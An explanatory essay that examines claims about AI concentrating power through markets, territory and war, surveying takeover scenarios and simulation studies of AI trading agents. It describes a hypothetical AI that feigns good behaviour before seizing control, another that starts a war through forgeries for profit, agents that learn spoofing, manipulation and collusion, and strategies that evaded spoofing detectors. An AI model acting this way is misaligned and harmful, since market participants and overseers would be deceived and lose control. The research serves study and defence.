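# AI and the concentration of power through markets, territory and war

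## What do these scenarios claim?

Some researchers, executives and officials warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a lasting concentration of power, in which a few people, one organisation, one state or an AI system can make decisions that others can no longer check or reverse. Most of the pathways they describe, or sequences of steps from an AI capability to large-scale harm, run through markets, territory or war. On the markets route, AI brings in so much money that its owner can use it to gain political control. The money may come from ordinary business or from market manipulation, which is trading or spreading information to create a false price and profit from it. On the territory route, AI makes it easier to seize and hold land or a government. On the war route, AI starts an armed conflict or causes escalation, in which one side makes an existing conflict more intense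 or more dangerous.

Writers attribute these events to four kinds of actor. The first is a small group that uses AI to do work that would otherwise require thousands of willing people. In an AI-enabled coup, such a group seizes a state illegitimately and relies on AI instead of human supporters. The second is a state, perhaps one with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological lead large enough to overpower all rivals. The third is misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and takes power for itself. The fourth is a group of many AI systems with different owners, whose interactions may bring down a market or mobilise an army without anyone intending it. Any of these actors could in principle take any of the routes. "AI could start a war" can therefore mean several quite different things, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing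 on the others.

### The systems in question

Much of the current discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained to predict text. LLMs can answer questions, reason in words and operate software. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

An LLM that writes an answer and stops can affect the world only through its readers. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and can act directly, for example by placing orders or running programs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the typical loop, in which the agent assesses a situation, acts, observes the result and reassesses. The paper stresses that the model is only one component. The actions open to it also depend on the software around it, its stored memory, its tools and its passwords, so the same model can be harmless in one setting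 and dangerous in another. An agent with permission to read a database but not write to it cannot alter the records, however clever it is, though it may still mislead the people who read its reports.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. A bank could train a trading agent this way, with profit as the reward. But that reward may leave out most of what the bank's managers care about. A profit figure does not record laws broken or people killed. Misalignment can start from such an omission, even if the system is neither conscious nor hostile. Money, continued operation and freedom of action are useful for many goals, so a system might pursue them even when its final goal is harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this does not mean every capable system will do so.

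### Early versions of the story

In *Stephen Hawking*, a May 2014 article in The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked readers to imagine a technology that outsmarts financial markets, invents more than human researchers can, manipulates human leaders and develops weapons that people cannot understand. They did not explain how it would do any of this. They also wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all, a distinction that later writers kept.

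The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, gives a fuller plan. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Making money and building weapons are both ways for a misaligned AI to take control. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that becomes good at improving itself, and it keeps improving until it has all six superpowers. It prepares in secret while pretending to behave well, then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing its human opponents.

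The same summary includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

People play the leading role in Tegmark's scenario. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* reprints the story that opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017), in which a secretive team inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds a self-improving AI called Prometheus. The team first has it do small online jobs, earning up to about $1 million a day. They then consider playing the stock market but decide against it, because new rules on derivatives have narrowed their options and they expect far better returns from selling their own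 products. Instead, they start a media company, which takes in more than $100 million a day after three months, and then a network of technology firms whose common ownership is hidden from outsiders.

The Omegas gain political control later, through persuasion. They run free news channels at a loss until viewers trust them. About two years after Prometheus' launch, they begin to use the channels to promote tax cuts, smaller armies and open borders, a programme meant to weaken every existing state. Parties that adopt it win one election after another. A charitable alliance financed by the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of governments, coups or uprisings remove the few dictators who hold out, and the planet ends up under a single power. The Omegas gain this power through markets, though hardly through the stock market, and war becomes rarer along the way. They may not stay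 in charge. Impett's *Prometheus Wired* notes that Tegmark insists Prometheus would sooner or later escape their control, and the small group's rule would then give way to a misaligned AI.

Writers who discuss territory tend to draw on colonial history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for advanced AI, compares a future superintelligence to the settlers who took Aboriginal land while treating Aboriginal institutions as negligible. It also discusses Hernán Cortés, who defeated the far more numerous Aztecs with a small force through timing, terror and alliances with discontented subject peoples. The settlers illustrate a gradual loss of land and institutions to a much stronger party, while Cortés illustrates a quick conquest by a party with modest advantages.

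Since 2025, a growing literature has treated concentration of power as a problem in its own right, including in cases where AI does exactly what its operators want. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decision support can all increase the influence of whoever runs the systems, without any AI acting independently.

### Musk's portfolio in five steps

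The best-known short version comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In a clip from a Werner Herzog documentary that Fortune published in August 2016, Musk said that the biggest risk was not an AI with a will of its own. What worried him was an AI that follows the will of the people who set its "utility function", the measure of success that it tries to make as large as possible. Suppose a hedge fund tells its AI only to maximise the value of the portfolio. The AI might conclude, Musk said, that the best way is to "short consumer stocks, go long defense stocks, and start a war". (To short a stock is to bet that its price will fall; to go long is to buy it in the hope of a rise.)

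Musk returned to the idea at a meeting of US state governors in July 2017, and this time he described how manipulating information could start a war. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) quotes him on fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases as ways to do this.

The actor appears to be a misaligned AI, since the fund's managers asked for profit, not war. But it would be a small group using AI if the managers suspected what the system was doing and let it run, and it might be a state if the fund belonged to a government. If a hundred funds ran similar agents and each agent nudged the news a little, the war could come without any one of them having planned it. These versions would look much the same from outside but would call for different remedies.

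Whoever the actor is, the hypothetical has to pass through five steps if it is to end in a concentration of power:

1. Capability. The system must foresee how a war would move share prices, and it must plan and carry out a deception that fools governments. Skill at forecasting prices does not establish skill at forging diplomatic correspondence.
2. Access. It needs a brokerage account with enough money in it, permission to trade without a person approving each order, and some channel through which its forgeries reach people who matter. The fund would probably grant the first two. It has no obvious reason to grant the third.
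3. Effect. Officials must believe the forgeries and act on them, in spite of their own intelligence services and the other side's denials. For the trade to pay, prices must also move in the expected direction before anyone exposes the fraud.
4. Conversion into lasting control. The fund, or the AI, must turn its profit or the disorder of the war into authority over other people. Musk's story has nothing on this step. It ends with a war and a more valuable portfolio.
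5. Failure of correction. Regulators could freeze the fund's accounts, prosecutors could charge its managers, engineers could shut the system down and the warring states could make peace. Lasting control requires that such remedies fail, and go on failing.

Capability, access and effect together determine whether AI can cause the first event, and the other two steps determine whether anyone ends up with lasting power. The war in Musk's hypothetical, for example, could kill a great many people without leaving anyone in permanent control.

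Readers of Bostrom already argued about conversion and correction in the comments below *Superintelligence 8*. One feared an AI that made trillions of dollars by trading, which its masters could spend on research into still more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets rather than let a single actor become so dominant, and that people would go back to buying paper shares in person.

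### Concentration and catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same kind of separation to AI risk as a whole. They use failure-mode analysis to trace a pathway link by link and identify which barrier would have to fail at each one. They consider three possible endpoints: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Each link needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not support the next.

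Concentration of power is one of the harms they examine, and they conclude that it does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. They use the term for disproportionate economic or political authority, even if that authority can be reversed. For example, a company might own most of the world's AI capacity while a legislature could still break it up. An argument that this would lead to catastrophe would have to explain how the company's influence becomes harmful and why the legislature, the courts and everyone else who might correct it cannot do so. They also do not treat spreading AI capabilities among many actors as automatically safe, since this may make the capabilities hard to monitor.

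A little probability notation makes the gap visible. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let $E$ be the event that humanity reaches any of the three endpoints, and let $Q$ be the chance of avoiding all of them once the catastrophe has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

The war in Musk's example would belong to the first term if it grew large enough to count as a catastrophe. However likely such wars became, they would add little to $P(E)$ if societies nearly always recovered with their institutions in human hands ($Q$ close to 1). A quiet transfer of authority like the one in Tegmark's story belongs to the second term because it involves no catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula, which is an identity and cannot be used to prove anything about causes. They also warn that a society that has not recovered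 by some date may still be able to recover later.

### Power over and power to

The step from profit to control is easy to miss, partly because the word "power" covers both. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes "power over" from "power to". One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Money, technology and computing capacity all give their holder this second kind of power.

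Bales uses the distinction to show that a tempting argument is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that when one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The second premise holds for illegitimate power over others, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but not for "power to". A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and so can do more, and the patients who recover can do more as well. AI systems are expected to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. That reason concerns "power to", so it doesn't support the conclusion that humans will lose power.

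The argument can be repaired in two ways. First, AI systems might seek "power over" humans as a means to other goals, because human labour is useful to them or because people might otherwise switch them off or build a competitor. Bales observes that this requires systems capable enough to overpower people but not so capable that human labour and resistance no longer matter. This repair is also simplest if force serves the systems better than trade, but trade is often less risky and uses fewer resources. Second, gaining or using "power to" can itself deprive people, for instance when a system takes land, factories or raw materials that are in limited supply.

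How much people stand to lose depends heavily on the scope of the system's goal, which Bales illustrates with a stock-trading AI. Advising on one trade within the next minute is a narrow goal. A system can achieve it with modest means and would gain little from running the world. Making unlimited money, at any time and by any method, is a broad goal, and more resources always help. Musk's instruction to maximise the portfolio sets a broad goal. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will come to have broad goals.

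He also distinguishes three ways in which people can lose power:

- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power over one's actions.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example through a lack of food, shelter or social ties.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. They might live well on their own territory and still have almost no say in what civilisation becomes.

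These terms fit a misaligned AI better than a human ruler, and Bales deliberately leaves aside the case of people who use AI to seize power. A dictator who governed through obedient machines could dominate or incapacitate nearly everyone, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still decide where civilisation goes. This would still be a concentration of power if nobody else could check or reverse the dictator's decisions.

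## Can an AI system manipulate a financial market?

A single trader can manipulate a market in three main ways: by trading so heavily that the price moves, by placing orders meant to mislead other traders, and by spreading false information. People did all of this long before AI. The open questions about AI are whether a system could find and carry out such a scheme on its own, and how much it could earn before costs, rivals or the authorities stopped it. Tacit collusion and market-wide crashes work differently and usually involve several systems.

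### Moving the price by trading

Price impact is the change in an asset's price caused by a trade. Buying tends to raise the price and selling tends to lower it, so a trader who buys and then sells the same amount normally loses a little on each trade. Whether the two trades can still make a profit depends on how price impact grows with the size of a trade.

Suppose an asset's price starts at 0, measured in ticks (the smallest possible price moves) from its initial level. Each trade permanently moves the price and executes midway between the old price and the new one. A trader buys 100 units one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by one tick. The first unit costs +0.5 and the last +99.5, for an average of +50. The price is now +100, and the trader sells all 100 units in one block.

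- If impact is linear, the block moves the price 100 times as far as a single unit does. The price falls back to 0, the block sells at an average of +50, and the profit is zero.
- If impact follows the square root of size, the block lowers the price by only $\sqrt{100} = 10$ ticks. It sells at +95, midway between +100 and +90, and the trader gains 45 ticks a unit, or 4,500 ticks in all.

The trader in the second case knows nothing about the asset's value and profits only from the difference between how small and large trades move the price.

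*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) turns this into a general condition. It defines a price manipulation as a round trip, a series of trades that adds up to zero, with a positive expected profit, whatever the trader's intent. It separates the permanent effect $U(q)$ of a trade of size $q$ from its immediate effect $P(q)$, which also includes any temporary part. If these functions do not change over time and the trader has enough trading periods, only a linear $U$ rules out manipulation. The proof shows how to exploit any nonlinear $U$. If a block moves the price less than the same quantity traded in small pieces, the trader buys in pieces and sells in blocks, and if it moves the price more, the trader does the reverse. The temporary part may take many shapes, provided that the immediate effect is at least half the permanent one. Execution at the midpoint meets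 that limit exactly, so the linear case above breaks even instead of losing money.

The mathematician Jim Gatheral reached a matching result for continuous trading. According to *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013), he showed that round trips make no money on average if and only if permanent impact is linear in the speed of trading.

Linear price impact does not rule out profitable manipulation if the market's depth changes. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which each unit traded moves the price by 1 in two early periods and by nothing in a third. A trader who buys $q$ units in each of the early periods and sells all $2q$ in the third can expect a profit of $q^2$. A manipulator would therefore like to buy when few others are trading and sell when many are.

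### What real markets add

Researchers who measure the impact of large orders usually find that it grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. This square-root law describes a whole order that a trader has split into pieces and executed over time. Under that law, a hundred small purchases made as one campaign lift the price by about 10 ticks, not 100. The asymmetry in the example disappears, so the theorem does not imply that a trader could profit from it. Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, present a model of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The model reproduces square-root impact, and they prove that it rules out price manipulation. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, argues that impact must adapt to the statistics of each participant's orders. If he is right, a manipulator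 cannot assume that the average impact of ordinary traders will apply to a very unusual sequence of trades.

A trade's impact on the price also fades. If the price in the example slipped from +100 to +50 before the trader sold the block, the block would sell at +45 and the trader would lose 5 ticks a unit. But this decay does not always prevent manipulation. *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) examines models in which impact is both nonlinear and temporary. These models allow manipulation unless a trade's impact falls extremely steeply at first, and the known conditions on the shape and decay of impact are necessary but not sufficient to rule manipulation out.

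The trader also pays fees and the gap between buying and selling prices on every unit. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of LLM trading agents whose orders were tested in backtests, simulations or live markets, and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. Other traders are a further obstacle, since they may notice a long run of purchases and sell into it. A broker or exchange that can link all the orders to one account may also ask why the account bought in a hundred orders and sold in one.

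### Can a learning system find the scheme?

A profitable manipulation may exist without anyone being able to find it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, July 2026) tested this in a simulated market designed to allow profitable manipulation. Each trade moved the price permanently, by an amount proportional to its size to the power 0.1, so doubling a trade raised its impact by only about 7%. Traders also paid a temporary cost that rose with the square of the trade's size. They had 21 steps, could buy or sell up to 15 units at each, and had to finish with no holdings.

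The researchers then compared two ways of finding the scheme. A reinforcement learning agent trained for 500 rounds and received only its holdings, the time and the price, with no equation for the market. The conventional method had the correct equation but had to estimate its three parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before computing the best strategy. The researchers tried every resulting strategy in 1,000 new simulations. They repeated the conventional method 100 times because its estimates varied so much. They also ran two strategies calculated from the true parameters, one of them restricted to a single buying speed and a single selling speed.

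The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step. It bought first because of how the researchers had written the reward, which differed from the cash earned. When they reversed a sign in the reward, the agent sold first and bought back at the end.

Average final cash, in units of 0.0001, was as follows at three levels of random price movement:

| Strategy | Low (0.002) | Intermediate (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
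|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learning agent, 500 rounds | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Estimated parameters, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimated parameters, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| True parameters, two speeds | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| True parameters, unrestricted | 23 | 25 | 48 |

At the intermediate level, the learning agent earned a small but statistically significant profit. The conventional method lost heavily with the same amount of data and roughly broke even with ten times as much, because it planned its trades using inaccurate estimates of the exponent. The true exponent was 0.1, but the average estimate at this level was 0.79 from 500 orders and 0.48 from 5,000. The agent learned directly from what was profitable, without estimating the exponent. When prices moved little, the estimates improved and the conventional method with 5,000 orders outperformed the agent.

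At the highest level, which the researchers derived from real trading in Microsoft shares, no strategy produced a profit distinguishable from luck. The average gains in the last column are positive for the agent and for both strategies with the true parameters, but random price movements are much larger. On the reported figures, even the unrestricted strategy would need more than ten thousand round trips before its profit could be distinguished from chance. The profit is also limited, because doubling the size of every trade slightly more than doubles the gain from moving the price but quadruples the temporary cost, so past a certain size having more money to trade does not help.

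Tsaknaki and colleagues show that a reinforcement learning agent told only to make money can find a loophole that its owner does not know exists. They do not argue that reinforcement learning creates manipulation where the market offers no opportunity for it. Whether real markets contain such loopholes, and how long they last, is a separate question.

### Learning to spoof

Spoofing, which US law defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...", lets a trader move a price without relying on its own purchases to do so. A typical spoofer buys some shares, places large bids slightly below the best current one, waits for others to read the bids as demand and raise the price, then sells the shares and cancels the bids. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models a trader who weighs the extra revenue from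 spoofing against the expected fine, and who spoofs less as the fine rises. Spoofing is hard to pick out among the many ordinary changes to the order book, but Cartea and colleagues note that the authorities have successfully prosecuted many traders for abuses of this kind.

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to study spoofing since at least 2015, when Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard published *Learning Unfair Trading*, which modelled what encourages a trader to spoof. They built manipulative actions into the model, and the learner learned when to use them.

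In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a trading agent only ordinary actions, none of them improper by itself. It could buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell its holdings, cancel its open orders, refresh its offers or do nothing. The simulated market had about a thousand other traders, including ten fast traders that predicted price moves from the order book. The agent's reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange, and it did not refer to spoofing.

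Byrd first trained a detector on a hand-written spoofing program. The detector read an agent's last 20 actions and scored them from 0 to 1 on how much they looked like spoofing. An agent that could buy and sell but not cancel orders scored essentially zero and earned about $405 a day. The unrestricted agent averaged 0.755, close to the 0.842 of a fixed spoofing strategy, and earned between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day depending on the size of its offers. Nearly all of this money came from the ten traders who relied on the order book. The other traders did slightly better than before, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

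Byrd then used the detector during training. In one version he reduced the agent's reward for a profitable sale when its recent actions looked like spoofing, and in another he made suspicious actions less likely. Average scores fell to 0.07 and 0.04. The agents still earned around $20,000 a day, about a third of what the unguided agent made in the same comparison. Byrd takes this as evidence that an agent can be profitable without spoofing. But the guided agents still cost the fast traders nearly fifty times as much as the agent that could not cancel orders. They may have found legitimate profits or a form of deception that the detector misses. Byrd cautions that such guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

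Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, model a market maker, a trader who stands ready to both buy and sell. In their model, the learned strategy spoofs more often when the market maker is more willing to hold a risky stock of the asset. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on detailed order data to predict how prices respond to new orders of different sizes and distances from the best price. They aimed to detect spoofing on cryptocurrency exchanges in real time.

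### Controls on trading agents

The agents in these experiments learned by trial and error from profit alone. An LLM already has a great deal of training and may behave quite differently. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) ran 1,680 simulated sessions with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had legitimate tasks, either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Every minute they received the state of the market and returned their orders. In some sessions, "gates" checked each order before it reached the market and could reject it. Detectors later inspected the orders for patterns that resemble spoofing and for self-matches, in which the same account is both buyer and seller.

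Neither model set off an alert on the buying task. As market makers they set off a few, all for self-matches rather than spoofing. Without gates, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when given no reminder about conduct, and in 2 of 30 when given a one-sentence reminder. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 ungated sessions, counting those with and without the reminder. The gates eliminated these alerts by rejecting any order that would match one of the account's own, so the absence of alerts is not evidence that the model has learned to behave better.

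The controls reduced trading as a side effect. The fuller set of gates cut Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly by limiting how many price levels the model could quote at once. The reminder reduced Haiku's trading without a detectable benefit.

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would escape the detectors, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They tested only one model and one wording of the request, and a model's refusal does not stop a person from using other software. Automated searches found order patterns that evaded the hand-written rules. A learned detector caught all of them, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a legitimate large market maker. Under all but the strictest control, the evasive strategies still lost money overall, because the misleading orders recovered only part of what the trader paid to trade.

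A further test suggests that spoofing stops gaining effect beyond some size. In a richer simulator, where prices moved only because other simulated traders reacted, a display of orders moved the price in the intended direction, but a display six times as large moved it no further. All of these figures come from simulated markets with simplified traders, and Nandi and colleagues say the figures do not establish how well the controls would work on a real exchange.

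A broker's controls see only the orders that pass through that broker. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, therefore propose four layers of supervision: checks beside each model, checks across each firm, regulator-run agents that look for suspicious patterns across institutions, and independent audits. They argue that a single test before deployment is no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

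### False information

A false news report can deceive more people than misleading orders, which only deceive traders who watch the order book. Two hoaxes give an idea of the size of the effect.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.9% in roughly two minutes, a paper loss of some $136 billion. It regained nearly all of this within a few more minutes. On 22 May 2023, several Twitter accounts with paid verification badges spread a fake photograph, probably made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and again recovered within minutes.

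These episodes show that false information can move even a very large market, at least briefly, and that a forger needs little capital and no trading skill to do it. Neither hoax is known to have made a trading profit for the people behind it. Someone who had prepared for the fall could have made one, though it would have been modest by the standards of the scenarios in question. A person who bet $100 million against the index before the 2013 hoax, and closed the bet at the bottom, would have gained about $900,000 before costs. Making $1 billion the same way would have required a bet of more than $110 billion, which is large enough to attract attention and move prices itself.

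Traders could quickly correct these lies, which were easy to check. Reporters stood outside the White House, and anyone in the area could look at the Pentagon. Prices may not recover so quickly from every lie. A forged document about a bank's losses might take days to disprove, and by then depositors could have withdrawn enough money to make the bank's trouble real. A list of known hoaxes also leaves out any successful deception that nobody uncovered.

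AI could make such deceptions easier to produce and better timed, and an agent with a trading account could trade before releasing one. Wider use of the same tools might make traders slower to believe a dramatic report from a single source. Neither hoax shows whether these things would happen, because people carried out the 2013 hoax and AI probably supplied only the picture in the 2023 one.

### Has it happened?

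None of these studies reports an enforcement case or a confirmed incident from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI agent manipulated a real market. This is weak evidence that no such manipulation occurred, because most of the studies used simulations and none was designed to count real cases. The opportunity is growing because brokers now let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders.

Authorities might also find it hard to bring a case. The US definition of spoofing requires intent to cancel an order, and under official guidance reckless trading does not count. Byrd suggests that an agent that learned to spoof without its owner's knowledge might not break the rule, even though other traders would lose money just as they do to a human spoofer. He adds that when the authorities do act, the penalties may come years after the trades.

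## Can trading systems collude or cause a crash without being told to?

A single trader can manipulate a market, but several trading systems in the same market can also cause harm that nobody planned. They may learn to compete less aggressively with one another, at other investors' expense, or they may all sell at once.

### How rivals collude without talking

Tacit collusion means that rivals earn more than they would by competing, without any agreement or communication. Suppose two traders meet in the same market every day. Each earns 1 a day if they compete and 2 a day if both hold back. If one competes while the other holds back, the one who competes earns 3 that day. The other then stops holding back too, and both earn 1 a day from then on.

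Whether it pays to defect depends on how much the traders care about later profits. Let $\delta$ be the value today of receiving 1 tomorrow. Holding back for ever is worth $2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 2/(1-\delta)$, and defecting is worth 3 now plus 1 on every later day. Collusion holds if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

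Each trader must value the next day at least half as much as the current one, a condition that anyone who trades daily can easily meet.

It is harder to know whether the other trader has defected. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, and a trader who mistakes such a move for a defection ends the collusion needlessly. If this happens with probability $q$ each day, and real defections are always noticed, the condition for collusion to last becomes $\delta(1-q) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the traders must value tomorrow at least 62.5% as much as today ($\delta \ge 0.625$). If false alarms are more likely than not, collusion cannot last, however patient the traders are.

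### Punishment and bad luck

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) looks for tacit collusion in a simulated market. A few speculators know what an asset is worth. Noise traders place random orders, and a large group of other investors ignores information about the asset and buys less as the price rises. A market maker sets the price. The speculators profit by buying below the asset's true value, but their buying pushes up the price and reveals what they know. As a group, they would earn more if each traded less aggressively.

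In the simplest version of this market, speculators could gain only modestly from colluding. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that two colluding speculators would each trade about a quarter less than two competing ones and earn one eighth more.

The speculators in Dou and colleagues' study used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a system keeps a table of the estimated earnings from each action in each situation. They could not communicate, and their tables took account of only one past period, yet under a wide range of conditions they earned more than competition would allow. Prices became less informative, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving prices. The speculators earned these higher profits for one of two reasons, depending on the market.

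When there was little random trading and the investors who ignore information had a large influence on the price, the speculators learned to punish defection. They held back while the price stayed near the level that restraint would produce. If it moved far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a time, and everyone's profits fell. This works only if the speculators can detect a defection from prices and if their own trades do not move the price so much that they have little profit left to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that these conditions cannot both hold when random trading is heavy or when prices already track the asset's value closely, so perfectly rational traders could not sustain collusion by threats in such a market.

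The Q-learners earned extra profits there anyway, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a speculator buys heavily on good news and random orders happen to push the price against it. Its table now shows a poor result for heavy buying, so it avoids that strategy and never gets the later results that would correct the table. A misleadingly good result does get corrected, because the speculator keeps using the strategy until its average result returns to normal. Aggressive strategies have the most variable results, so speculators are most likely to abandon them. All the speculators end up trading cautiously, which earns them more as a group.

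Less random trading strengthens collusion by punishment but weakens collusion by learning bias. Patience, the $\delta$ in the example above, affects collusion by punishment but has little effect on collusion by learning bias. Collusion by punishment mainly hurts investors who ignore information, while collusion by learning bias mainly hurts noise traders.

Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. All their speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which the researchers say helps collusion but is not strictly necessary. They argue that real firms might also settle on similar basic algorithms, because if one firm upgraded, the others would follow until nobody earned much. The history of high-speed trading gives reason to doubt this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the race for faster connections as a trap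 in which each firm paid for speed to avoid losing money to faster rivals, even though competition then wiped out the gains. The same pressure could lead firms to buy better algorithms.

### Speculators that build bubbles

The speculators in that study reacted to the recent past. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) examines speculators that plan ahead. Their market also contains trend-followers, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen. The speculators buy together until the trend-followers join in, then sell to them at the inflated price. They can also do the reverse, driving the price down first.

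Collusion to create a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do. If one defects so early that no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing the defector. In the simulations, reinforcement learning agents with a planning component overcame both problems without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they learned to create bubbles and then profit from ending them.

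Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank (ECB) forum, describes the coordinated selling as a "crash-like reversal" and reports higher volatility. The strategy is both tacit collusion and market manipulation, and it depends on trend-followers who keep chasing prices. The speculators would presumably earn less if the trend-followers learned from their losses, or if investors who bet against mispriced assets had enough money. Goldstein adds that early theoretical work suggests human traders may keep an advantage over AI in many cases.

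### Studies that find competition or fragile collusion

Other simulations have produced competition. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, trained several market makers and compared the gaps between their buying and selling prices. One that trained without a competitor quoted an average gap of 4.96 in the simulation's units. A second, which trained against the first and was rewarded for its own profit, quoted a gap of 4.19, about 16% narrower. A third, rewarded for reducing its rival's profit, took a large share of the trade and narrowed the average gap, which benefited customers.

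The experiment's design made collusion unlikely. Each agent could see the price, the time and its own holdings and cash, but nothing about its rivals, so it could not tell when one of them defected. The newcomers trained against a market maker whose strategy was fixed, so it could not learn to cooperate in return. An agent that gains when its rival loses also has no reason to protect their joint profits. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes an experiment by Cont and Xiong with the opposite outcome. Competing market makers trained by reinforcement learning settled on gaps wider than the competitive level.

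Tran and Yu question whether these profit figures can prove collusion, because in their view rivals collude only if they would punish a defector, and high profits do not show whether they would. To test for punishment, they copied a running simulation and forced one agent to defect in the copy. For example, if two firms both charge 1.81, they make one charge 1.63 for a single period. Both versions then continue with the same random numbers, so any difference between them in the other firm's next price is a response to the cut.

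The test gave mixed support to Dou and colleagues. Q-learning traders in a noisy market moved 86% of the way from competitive to fully collusive trading. But when one trader defected, the others never reacted, and the defection was profitable. The collusive trading came from the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had described. In a market with little noise, the other traders did react, but too weakly to make defection unprofitable. Q-learners that set prices for goods punished defection much harder, cutting their own price by 1.3 times the defector's cut.

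Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train small LLMs to set prices, each against one of three kinds of rival. They later paired each model with a copy of itself. The results below come from one training run for each kind of rival. The profit index is 0 for competition and 1 for a monopoly.

| Rival during training | Profit index with a copy | Share of a price cut that the copy matched | Did undercutting pay? |
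|---|---:|---:|---|
| A copy of the model | 0.10 | 0% | No clear effect |
| A rival that repeats the model's last price | 0.96 | 0% | Yes |
| A rival that often undercuts | 0.96 | 100% | No |

The last two pairs earned the same profits, but only the pair trained against an undercutting rival would have defended them. Even this defence was weak. It appeared in four of nine runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable because the pair had settled above the monopoly price. No LLM discovered on its own that a costly price war would stop the undercutting rival. Q-learners discovered this in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about thirty times as much experience.

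LLMs without this extra training rarely punished rivals. The traders did so only when Tran and Yu had told them to. Among nine pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one, so their written reasoning was a poor predictor of their behavior.

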